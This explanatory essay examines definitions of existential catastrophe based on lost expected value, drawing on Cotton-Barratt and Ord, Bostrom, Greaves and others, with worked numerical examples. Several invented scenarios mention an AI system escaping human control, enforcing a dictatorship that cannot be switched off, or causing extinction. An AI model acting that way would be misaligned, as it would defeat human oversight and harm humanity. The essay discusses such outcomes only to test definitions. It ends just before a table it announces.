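# Defining AI catastrophe by the loss of expected value

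## What does it mean to define a catastrophe by lost expected value?

An AI catastrophe is a very great harm that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. The term has no settled definition, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure such harms. One option is to count deaths or money, as laws and AI companies usually do when they set thresholds. Another is to draw the line at human extinction. Tail-loss measures, familiar from finance, count only the worst outcomes, for instance by averaging the loss in the worst 5% of cases. Some philosophers instead measure how much of the future's expected value an event destroys, as a share of what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately.

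*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large part of expected value. Researchers use the term for events that end or drastically worsen humanity's long-term future, and the two philosophers wanted a definition that would settle borderline cases earlier ones had left open. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves later expressed their definition as a formula in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023).

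### The terms

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean anything we care about and want in the world. Their definition doesn't include a theory of value, so a utilitarian can read value as total happiness while somebody else adds freedom or knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that how serious a risk is, and whether it is a risk at all, depends on a standard of evaluation, so we have to choose one before measuring any loss. For his own calculations, he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place.

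Greaves uses "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by an equally capable successor need not count as a loss. The value of humanity's future includes its effects on animals and any other welfare subject, meaning any being whose life can go well or badly for it. It excludes things that would happen anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

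A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. Nobody can observe how often civilisations like ours collapse, so the probability of a catastrophe on that scale has to rest on judgement. Bostrom treats it as the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it turns out to be empty.

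An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a one in ten chance of paying £50, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of £5, although it will never pay £5.

Here, an event is something that happens and makes some futures more likely and others less. It need not be sudden or violent. A post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis quotes Toby Ord's example of a civilisation that irrevocably gives up further technological progress. The decision involves no destruction or deaths, but Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe if the future could have been far better than the present. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child.

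"Risk" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "existential risk" for the chance of an existential catastrophe and "catastrophe" for the event itself, but many writers conflate the two. For example, Convergence Analysis cites a paper in which certain pandemics each have a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which could mean either that one such pandemic in ten thousand would end humanity or only that one in ten thousand might.

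Outside this literature, "risk" has at least five technical meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out. In many disciplines, the standard meaning is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. This meaning entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, and analysts commonly measure severity by the number of people killed. A definition by lost expected value takes the same approach but measures severity by the value lost across the whole future.

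### An invented example

Suppose humanity has only three possible futures, with made-up values and probabilities. In the first, people flourish, and this is worth 100. In the second, life goes on in a poor state that has become effectively permanent, a condition the literature calls lock-in, and this is worth 20. The third is extinction, worth 0. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected value is 60 + 6 + 0 = 66.

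We can compare two events. In the first, a dictatorship backed by AI takes control of the world. It kills nobody and appears permanent, though there is a small chance that it will fall and people will flourish after all. In the second, somebody uses AI to help create a pandemic that kills 50 million people. Society recovers almost completely, but the world is slightly more fragile than before, and the probability of flourishing falls by one percentage point while the probability of extinction rises by the same amount.

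| | Value | Probability beforehand | After the dictatorship | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing future | 100 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Poor, locked-in future | 20 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| **Expected value** | | **66** | **22** | **65** |
| **Lost share** | | | **67%** | **1.5%** |
| **People killed by the event** | | | **0** | **50 million** |

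The lost share comes from Greaves's formula:

lost share = (expected value before − expected value given the event) ÷ (expected value before − expected value given immediate, painless extinction)

The lost share is (66 − 22) ÷ (66 − 0), or 67%, for the dictatorship and 1 ÷ 66, or about 1.5%, for the pandemic. An event is an existential catastrophe if its lost share exceeds a threshold, α. Greaves leaves α open and considers both 50% and 90% reasonable. The dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%.

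Assigning extinction a value of zero doesn't affect the size of the losses. Adding 50 to all three values raises the expected value to 116, or to 72 after the dictatorship and 50 after extinction, but the fall is still 44 and the benchmark is still 66. Greaves notes that the choice of zero point doesn't matter because the value of the future is itself a difference. The losses do depend on the distances between the values of the futures.

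Counting deaths reverses this ranking, since the pandemic kills 50 million people and the dictatorship kills none. Defining catastrophe by extinction also reverses it, because the pandemic raises the probability of extinction to 0.11 while the dictatorship leaves it at 0.10. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give this sort of contrast in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* as their reason for not measuring existential severity by mortality alone. A large and healthy population could remain powerless permanently, while the survivors of enormous mortality might still recover.

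The 50 million deaths count for so little because the future could contain so many lives. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 human lives of normal length are still to come. Fifty million is five parts in a billion of that total, so nearly all of the pandemic's 1.5% comes from the extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom draws here on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war cuts off all later history.

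Someone who rejects this can express their objection within the framework by changing the values. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 90 instead of 100 if 50 million people die on the way to it, because those who die have a claim that possible future people lack. The expected value after the pandemic is then 59.1, and the lost share is about 10%, which is seven times as much as before but still far below the share lost to the dictatorship.

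### The two ends of the scale

Measuring loss as a share of expected value requires one reference point for no loss and another for total loss. Greaves uses the future as it stood before the event for the first and painless extinction for the second. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, the performance of a single AI agent as judged by its designer's preferences, and uses different reference points.

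Their upper point is the baseline value, the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase already produces less value than that. Few people would call a broken vase a catastrophe, so the definition needs a lower point to give a sense of scale. The usual worry about AI is harm as a by-product, so the worst that a malicious agent could do is a poor fit for this point. The three researchers compare such harm to that done by people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to hurt its animals, which is terrible for the animals but arguably still much better than deliberate torture.

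Marklund and colleagues set the lower point at what they call orthogonal value, which is roughly the value of a world whose arrangement has nothing to do with what the designer wants. They illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft. If a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks, the orthogonal world might be the same space filled with random blocks, or with nothing but air. The city is gone, but it is very unlikely that anything the player detests has replaced it. The agent's performance is catastrophic to a given degree when expected value has fallen at least that fraction of the way from the baseline, the upper point, to the orthogonal value. In a toy grid world where they can calculate both, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a fall to 3.9 is halfway to the orthogonal value.

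This has the same structure as Greaves's formula but a different floor. The choice of floor matters because, as Greaves says, extinction works as a benchmark only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad.

### Judging before and after the fact

The calculations so far judge an event ex ante, by the probabilities before anyone knows how things turn out. One could also judge it ex post, by what happens. Suppose the dictatorship in the example collapses after thirty years and the flourishing future arrives. Ex post, the takeover removed very little of the future's value, even though ex ante it destroyed two thirds of the expected value and the later collapse restored much of that loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a recovery an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before it.

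Greaves considers the ex post definition reasonable, but it has two awkward results. First, people living just after an AI-backed takeover could say only that it was probably an existential catastrophe, since the regime might not last. Second, trivial acts could qualify. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and, in time, who is born. If that chain of events leads to a permanent tyranny a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong, because no one could have foreseen the outcome and it gives nobody a reason not to help strangers. She still prefers the ex ante definition.

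Under the expected-value definition, whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on somebody's information, because a low enough chance of recovery makes it one. For Sienicki and Sienicki, however, a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, just as a low chance of survival is not extinction. An analyst who says "existential catastrophe" may therefore mean that the future is lost, or that it is probably lost.

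The lost share also doesn't measure how likely the event was, which comparing risks requires. Suppose the dictatorship has a one in a thousand chance of happening and the pandemic has a one in ten chance. Multiplying each chance by the fall in expected value gives 0.044 points for the dictatorship and 0.1 for the pandemic. The pandemic is then the greater risk, although only the dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%.

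### What the answer depends on

Every result in the example depends on the values and probabilities someone assigns. If the values stay the same but the dictatorship has a 0.40 chance of falling, with 0.50 for the poor future and 0.10 for extinction, the lost share drops from 67% to 24%. Two analysts who disagree only about how long such regimes last would therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe had taken place.

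The values assigned to the futures matter just as much. If the poor future is dull and worth 90, the original dictatorship removes about 6% of expected value. If the poor future is miserable enough to be worth −50, the lost share is 183%, which makes the dictatorship worse than extinction. At −200, the expected value of the future before either event is zero, so extinction would remove no expected value, and the lost share would be undefined because the formula divides by zero.

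Much of this difficulty would go away if there were no middle future. With only a flourishing future and extinction, the lost share is the proportion by which the probability of flourishing falls, and nobody needs to assign a value to anything in between. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against treating the future as so nearly all or nothing. One of their reasons, given in the research organisation Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, is that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can influence which ones do. In the example, the dictatorship leaves the chance of extinction unchanged. It moves 0.55 of probability from a future worth 100 to one worth 20, so the whole loss comes from that 80-point gap, which no one has measured.

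## Why was expected value proposed in place of extinction or lost potential?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at expected value by testing two existing definitions of existential catastrophe on hypothetical cases. One definition covered only human extinction, while the other, Bostrom's, also included the destruction of humanity's potential. In one case, the catastrophe would be dated thousands of years too late under the extinction definition. In another, it was unclear whether a catastrophe had occurred under Bostrom's definition.

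### Extinction and the supervolcano

The extinction definition, which is natural and easy to understand, says that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. But in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and nobody survives.

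The regime did most of the damage long before the eruption, and once it was in place, humanity was bound to go extinct sooner or later. In the made-up values used earlier, the takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 66 to 20, and the eruption can remove only what remains of the 20. Yet under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Someone worried only about extinction might stockpile food for volcanic winters and care about the regime only to the extent that it made extinction more likely.

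In other cases, the extinction definition doesn't cover the disaster. Greaves gives the example of extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening human extinction. She also points out that extinction has to be premature to count, since the universe will eventually become unable to support life whatever anyone does.

The extinction definition has the advantage of being purely descriptive. Whether anyone is still alive is a question of fact, and people with very different values can agree on the answer. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, objects that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions, and proposes separating the study of extinction from the ethics of it. According to Greaves, Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her in correspondence that a descriptive definition might have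 advantages. She is not convinced, and notes that extinction is the only purely descriptive definition anyone has offered. Someone could try to write a broader one by listing the kinds of regime and collapse that count, but they would be relying on their own view of which futures are bad.

### A slight chance of escape

Bostrom's definition handles the supervolcano case well. It comes from his *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes a "terminal" risk as one that either kills its victims or permanently takes away much of their potential to live as they hope to. For one person, this could mean death, severe brain damage or life in prison. An existential risk is a terminal risk to all of humankind.

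In the 2013 version, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". Bostrom lists several ways to lose this potential without extinction. Humanity might never reach technological maturity, which he describes as close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. In Example A, this definition correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover.

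Example B differs only in that humanity has a slight chance of one day escaping the regime. If the takeover did not permanently destroy humanity's potential, then it was not an existential catastrophe, although we have the same reasons to prevent it as we have to prevent existential catastrophes. If we say that it did, and humanity later escapes, then we were wrong to call the loss permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the difficulty to the fact that potential "isn't binary". The takeover reduces it without eliminating it, and Bostrom's wording gives no rule for cases in between.

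They therefore ask instead whether an event destroys "a large fraction of expected value". If the chance of escape in Example B is 1%, and flourishing is still worth 100 and life under the regime 20, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. It was 66 before, so the takeover removes 68% of it. A later escape would not change that figure, because it is based on the probabilities at the time of the takeover.

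The expected value definition requires a value and a probability for every possible future, which may seem like a lot to require just to settle a borderline case. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that Bostrom's definition requires similar judgments, though less explicitly. Applying the phrase "desirable future development" requires deciding what is desirable, and saying that humanity had the potential for something assumes that it had some chance of happening.

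The two definitions also differ on extinction itself. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be relatively benign on some theories of value, because his definition does not require the outcome to be bad all things considered. The expected-value definition does. Someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness could therefore accept that extinction would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense but deny that it would be one in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

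Cotton-Barratt and Ord also conclude from Example B that if humanity enters the regime and the hope of escape later disappears, there have been two existential catastrophes, because the second event destroys most of the expected value left after the first. This is true only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. If it is worth 20 on a scale where flourishing is worth 100, losing the 1% chance of escape lowers expected value from 20.8 to 20, a loss of about 4%. For the loss to exceed half, life under the regime would have to be worth less than about 1.

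If the regime is worth exactly 0, the takeover reduces expected value by 59 points and the end of hope reduces it by 1, yet both are existential catastrophes. The definition measures each loss against the expected value left at the time, so two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in size.

### Three readings of "potential"

Ord, one of the two people who proposed the expected-value definition, returned to potential five years later. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reports that he explicitly includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", so Example B now qualifies. He leaves the thresholds vague, except that the greater part of our potential must be gone and very little must remain. He also deliberately avoids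 defining precisely how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

Greaves tries three ways of filling that gap, two of which she finds in an endnote to Ord's book.

On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Greaves compares losing potential to skipping a party where you would have met the love of your life, which may rule out a whole possible future. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowers the value of the best possible future.

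Her counterexample is a more precise version of Example B. A global dictatorship takes over, and its structure and advanced technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Greaves thinks this should clearly be able to count as an existential catastrophe. But the best future still possible is one where the overthrow succeeds and people flourish. If that future is worth 100, potential was 100 before the takeover and is roughly 100 after it, so the dictatorship has destroyed almost no potential.

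Another problem with defining catastrophe as lost potential is that perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves says that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together, atom for atom. In that case, nothing would reduce our potential. We could count only realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic because its probability is high enough. Once probabilities matter, it is hard to see why they should matter only at a cut-off such as 1%, with a future at 1.1% counting in full and one at 0.9% not counting at all.

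This leads Greaves to read potential as expected value. The dictatorship is so bad because it shifts a great deal of probability from very good futures to very bad ones, and expected value is the standard way to measure such a shift. On this reading, definitions by lost potential and by lost expected value pick out the same events. She thinks using the term "expected value" directly is less confusing, though she admits her argument is not watertight.

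The remaining possibility is that potential means the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. This is closer to how people talk about a gifted child, whose potential depends on what she could do rather than what she probably will do. Greaves rejects this definition because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because humanity is not expected to act well. For example, dictators who followed the best policy would give up power, so assuming good behaviour rules out the outcome the definition is supposed to capture.

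Her objection is weaker when good behaviour would come too late. If an AI system enforces the dictatorship and not even the dictators can switch it off, the future is bleak however well people act from then on, so potential in this sense has fallen. This reading of potential fails mainly for regimes that last because the people in charge want them to.

### The case for keeping the word

In a 2019 talk about his book, Ord describes our potential as what we could achieve if we get through the present period of danger and "continue striving for a better world". This sounds more like the good-behaviour reading than expected value. It also allows us to distinguish losing an opportunity from wasting it, a distinction that expected value blurs. Convergence Analysis holds that a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well is not an existential catastrophe. Measured by expected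 value, however, an event that made such a future almost certain could be as bad as one that ruled out anything better.

Ord also argues that many moral traditions support protecting humanity's potential. People can care about it because of those a catastrophe would kill, or because of everything the future could contain. They can also think that we owe it to earlier generations to pass on what they built, that a species which gambles with its whole future lacks prudence and wisdom, or that we may be the only beings anywhere able to understand the universe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "value" could in principle include all of this, but a duty to earlier generations does not fit easily into a calculation that multiplies value by probability. When an interviewer remarked on the emotional language of the talk, Ord said he had favoured framings that make the case seem obvious over ones that make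 it seem "geeky".

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Kritika Maheshwari criticizes the word "potential". She observes that if our potential is the set of all futures that remain open, it includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering, and extinction would be bad partly because we would lose those too. She suggests that Ord could count only good futures, or speak of our positive potential. Either change would solve this problem, but somebody would then have to say which futures are good, and a list of good futures still doesn't let us compare a 1% chance of reaching them with a 60% chance.

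A definition based on lost potential handles one far-fetched case better than a simple expected-value definition does. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in constant torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would through extinction, so the simple expected-value definition counts the event as an existential catastrophe. But humanity then has all the options it had before, so it would be strange to say that its potential is gone. Greaves's own preferred definition excludes the case by requiring the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom's and Ord's definitions already do.

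### Existential eucatastrophe

Expected value can measure not only large losses but also large gains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain a "eucatastrophe", a word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope".

An escape from the regime in Example B is a eucatastrophe. Just before the escape, the expected value of the future is 20.8. If the escape restores humanity's initial prospects, expected value returns to 66, a gain of more than twice the value before the escape. Greaves finds it natural to call the takeover a catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe, because this recognizes both that avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice on the evidence available at the time, and that things turned out far better than anyone had reason to expect.

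Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the Earth has probably seen at least one eucatastrophe already, when life began. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may be others, if they weren't inevitable. They say that under Bostrom's definition we compare ourselves with the best we could have reached, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural. If life never appears on a planet where it might have, few people would describe the billions of empty years that follow as a catastrophe.

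Cotton-Barratt and Ord also suggest that existential hope calls for its own kind of work. They distinguish people who try to avert specific threats from people who try to prepare the world for whatever comes, and count the second group as increasing existential hope. Greaves doubts that this distinction holds, since preparing for unknown dangers also reduces risk. The same difficulty arises in the announcement of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, which gave MIRI, an AI safety organisation, as an example of reducing risk but immediately added that if MIRI aimed to build a safe AI, it was also increasing hope. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) has since argued for improving futures in which humanity survives.

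Greaves uses a simple model to show when the two aims diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 if the arrival of advanced AI goes well and 20 if it goes badly but humanity survives. At even odds, the expected value is 60. Success would add 40 and failure would remove 40, so success is a eucatastrophe, failure is a catastrophe, and anything that improves the odds serves both aims. For an optimist who puts the chance of success at 95%, the expected value is 96, so success would add only 4 while failure would remove 76.

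A pessimist who gives success a 5% chance starts from an expected value of 24. Success would more than quadruple that value, while failure would reduce it by only 4 points, or 17%. If AI then went badly, as the pessimist had warned, they would have to say it was not an existential catastrophe, because their forecast already included nearly all of the loss.

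## What must be specified before the definition gives an answer?

An optimist and a pessimist about advanced AI can agree on what every future would be worth and still disagree about whether a failure would be an existential catastrophe, because they start from different probabilities. The definition gives no verdict until somebody supplies those probabilities, a value for each future, and a rule for how an event changes the probabilities. Greaves gives each of these a place in an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

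E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value function, which assigns a number to every way the world could go, and p is the probability distribution over those ways before the event. E[V, p] is the expected value of V under p. p_C is p adjusted so that C is certain to happen. X is the proposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly, and p_X is p adjusted in the same way for X. As long as extinction would lower expected value, the inequality holds exactly when C's lost share exceeds the threshold, α.

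For the AI-backed dictatorship in the three-futures example, the left side is 44. The right side is 33 if α is 50% and 59.4 if α is 90%, so the dictatorship counts as a catastrophe only at the lower threshold.

The choice of zero point doesn't affect the comparison, because each side is a difference between two expected values. Neither does the choice of unit, because multiplying every value by the same positive number multiplies both sides equally. Similarly, "halfway between freezing and boiling" is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, whereas what counts as "twice as hot" depends on the scale.

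The words "immediately" and "painlessly" also limit the benchmark to the loss of the future, excluding the suffering of dying. A real extinction would presumably involve suffering, so the share of value lost could be slightly more than 100%.

### Whose probabilities?

The most permissive option is to use the evaluator's own degrees of belief, however they arrived at them. Greaves prefers evidential probability, meaning how likely a proposition is given a particular body of evidence. On her account, this probability has a correct value, which may be hard to work out, so a careless forecaster can be wrong about it. It still varies with the person and the date, because an engineer inside an AI company and a voter outside it have different evidence, and both will have more next year. Philosophers also disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one set of probabilities.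 If it sometimes permits several, an AI takeover might be an existential catastrophe on some of them and not on others.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, but the chances found in fundamental physics don't work for their definition. If physics is deterministic at that level, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, so expected value never changes and nothing counts as a catastrophe.

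Greaves looks to higher-level theories instead. In any everyday description of the world, a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, even if the motion of its particles determines the result in advance. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks our best theories of political systems might similarly recognise a sense in which such a statement is true.

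There are many higher-level theories, and two of them, such as psychology and political science, might give different chances that the same regime will survive. Greaves thinks it possible that one level of description is the right one for this purpose, but also that an event is a catastrophe only relative to some level. She leans towards evidential probability because of this complication.

Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophic performance by an AI agent has the same structure, and it also requires choosing whose uncertainty the probabilities express. Researchers commonly use the agent's uncertainty in such models, but Marklund and colleagues use the designer's. Some of that uncertainty is ignorance about the world, and the rest exists because the designer hasn't yet had time to write down what they know or want. The designer's preferences are therefore uncertain too, whereas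 Greaves holds V fixed and varies only the probabilities. Marklund and colleagues also average over all the agents the design process might produce, so one disastrous agent doesn't by itself make performance catastrophic in their sense.

### When does an event "bring about" a loss?

Comparing the probabilities before and after an event is the natural way to measure what it did, but this fails badly if they are evidential probabilities. Extinction leaves nobody to lower their estimate of the future. A permanent dictatorship might also give people good reason, year after year, to hope that it is about to fall, so their expectations would never drop either. Subjective probabilities are worse, because a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make somebody far more pessimistic about humanity's prospects, and would then count as an existential catastrophe.

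Greaves therefore takes the evaluator's probabilities at a single time and calculates what they would be if the event were certain. The usual method is conditioning, which means ruling out every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Conditioning has its own flaw, which she illustrates with a case called Secret lock-in.

Suppose a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everybody. A resistance forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows this. Let D be the event that humanity finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe was the takeover, and D is only the arrival of bad news.

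We can illustrate the effect of conditioning here with invented numbers. Suppose the future is worth 20 if the regime is locked in, 80 if it isn't, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. People give lock-in a probability of 10%. Strong evidence of lock-in might emerge, and there is a small chance it would be misleading.

| Possibility | Before | Conditioned on D | Imaged on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, evidence found | 9% | 90% | 10% |
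| Locked in, no evidence found | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Not locked in, misleading evidence found | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Not locked in, no evidence found | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | **74** | **26** | **74** |
| **Lost share** | | **65%** | **0%** |

Conditioning on D removes the two rows in which nobody finds evidence, and most of what remains is lock-in. Expected value falls from 74 to 26, a loss of 65%, so at a threshold of 50% the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. By the same reasoning, if a company learned that one of its AI systems had escaped human control a month earlier, the discovery could count as a catastrophe in addition to the escape.

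The last column uses counterfactual imaging, Greaves's preferred operation. Imaging takes the probability of each possibility in which D doesn't happen and, instead of discarding it, moves it to what would have been the case if D had happened, holding fixed everything that D doesn't cause. Finding evidence of lock-in doesn't cause lock-in, so the 89% moves to possibilities in which the regime is still not locked in and the evidence is misleading. The probability of lock-in stays at 10% and expected value stays at 74, so D destroys no expected value.

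Imaging excludes backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from an event back to its likely causes. An example is the claim that if people found such evidence, the regime would probably be locked in. Imaging would still count any effects of the discovery itself, such as the resistance giving up.

The same distinction arises in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that contains a small prize. A reliable predictor has already put a larger prize in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Leaving the small prize is evidence that the larger one is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning on the choice therefore favours taking only the closed box, while imaging favours taking both. Philosophers still argue about which is right, which is one reason Greaves says she prefers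 imaging but doesn't claim to prove it correct.

She also concedes that it has little practical importance. Counting D as a catastrophe would not lead anyone to waste resources preventing it, because there is probably no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

The before-and-after comparison works if expected value is calculated with objective chances. The chance that the dictatorship would last was already close to 1 when it took power, so the takeover reduces expected value and the discovery doesn't. Under Greaves's version for chances, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value falls far enough between them. This locates the loss in time, but it doesn't determine how to divide the loss between a takeover and a war that both happen in that period.

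### Catastrophes that have already happened

Imaging creates a difficulty when people already know the event happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, everyone has known about it since, and somebody asks in 2023 whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. By then the takeover is part of the evidence, so its probability is already 1. Imaging on it changes nothing, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the definition doesn't count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, however bad it was. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes.

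Greaves replies that the verdict is relative to a time. The takeover isn't an existential catastrophe relative to 2023, but it was one relative to the probabilities that held before it happened. She compares this with the problem of old evidence in the philosophy of science. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so on a simple account of confirmation the orbit shouldn't have made his theory any more probable, though people generally think it did. She expects whatever solves that problem to solve this one too.

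Her reply leaves the analyst to choose a date, and the choice can determine whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 70 if there is no takeover, 22 if there is one and 0 after extinction. In 2005 the probability of a takeover is 2%, so expected value is about 69 and a takeover would remove 68% of it. By 2009 the probability has risen to 95% and expected value has already fallen to about 24, so a takeover would remove only 10% of it. If people lost control over AI slowly enough to see it coming, the final step might not count as an existential catastrophe when judged from any date just before it, although the whole process would count as one when judged from the beginning.

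### Must the loss be permanent?

Greaves's preferred definition requires a permanent loss to exclude a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", in which a sadist tortures an astronomical number of people this century. The disasters people actually worry about all permanently lower the value of the future.

The definition must specify what "permanent" means, because in one sense the sadist's damage is permanent too. If we measure the value of the future from the 2020s onwards, it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large part of it. We can exclude this case by requiring a large loss when we measure from every later date as well, since the sadist causes no loss of value from 2200 onwards.

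Greaves describes this condition as a trade-off because it focuses attention on the realistic cases but makes the definition more complicated and less general. Adding a requirement that the catastrophe come from poorly managed technology would involve the same trade-off.

The condition might exclude more than an imaginary sadist. In a 2024 commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo argues that human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if another intelligent, sentient species were likely to evolve. For extinction caused by an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, he assumes that a successor species would take 132 million years to appear on average, and that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no successor appears in time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

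That figure rests on very little evidence. The 132 million years is twice the time between the last mass extinction and the appearance of humans, which is a single case, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Greaves lists the origin of intelligence among the events that may have been very unlikely beforehand, in which case it would be unlikely to happen again. Grilo makes an exception for AI, because a malevolent AI system that caused human extinction would probably keep control of the future, leaving later species no chance to shape it.

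His argument also shows that X must be defined precisely. If X means only that *Homo sapiens* disappears, then an asteroid that kills everybody has a lost share of about 100% whatever evolves afterwards, because the benchmark includes the same successors. If X means the end of all intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth, which is how Greaves uses "humanity", then on Grilo's assumptions the asteroid destroys only a small share. The same issue arises with AI, since Greaves allows that if an AI system without feelings replaced us and then created large numbers of beings with excellent lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe.

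### Whose welfare counts, and how much?

The values of V used so far were invented. In practice, V comes from a theory of value, and the choice of theory changes both the loss and the benchmark.

On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so extinction is enormously bad because it prevents so many lives. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Greaves says it is less clear what these views imply about extinction, and there are many versions. On a simple version that counts only people already alive, the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of about eight billion lives.

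The simple person-affecting view can lengthen the list of existential catastrophes, because the formula measures loss as a proportion of everything at stake. A theory that makes extinction less bad therefore lowers the amount of loss other events need to qualify. Suppose a pandemic kills five billion of the eight billion people alive, and society then recovers completely. On the total view, those deaths are a minute fraction of all the lives still to come. On the simple person-affecting view, they are about 60% of everything at stake, so the pandemic is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%.

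Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, can make extinction good. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas study this in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). They compare future generations with a background population, meaning everyone whose lives our choices can't affect. Suppose there are N individuals in the background with average welfare b, and avoiding a catastrophe adds F people with average welfare f. The overall average then changes by

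F × (f − b) ÷ (N + F)

When N is much larger than F, this is close to F × (f − b) ÷ N. The stakes therefore grow in proportion to the number of future people, much as they do on the total view. But if those people are worse off than the background, avoiding the catastrophe makes the world worse, even if every one of them has a life worth living.

Suffering-focused views prioritize relief from suffering over happiness. To see how this affects the lost share, we can split the values in the three-futures example into happiness and suffering. Suppose the flourishing future contains 130 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and the poor, locked-in future contains 60 and 40. Subtracting suffering from happiness gives the original values of 100 and 20. The next table gives suffering increasing weight, with the probabilities unchanged.

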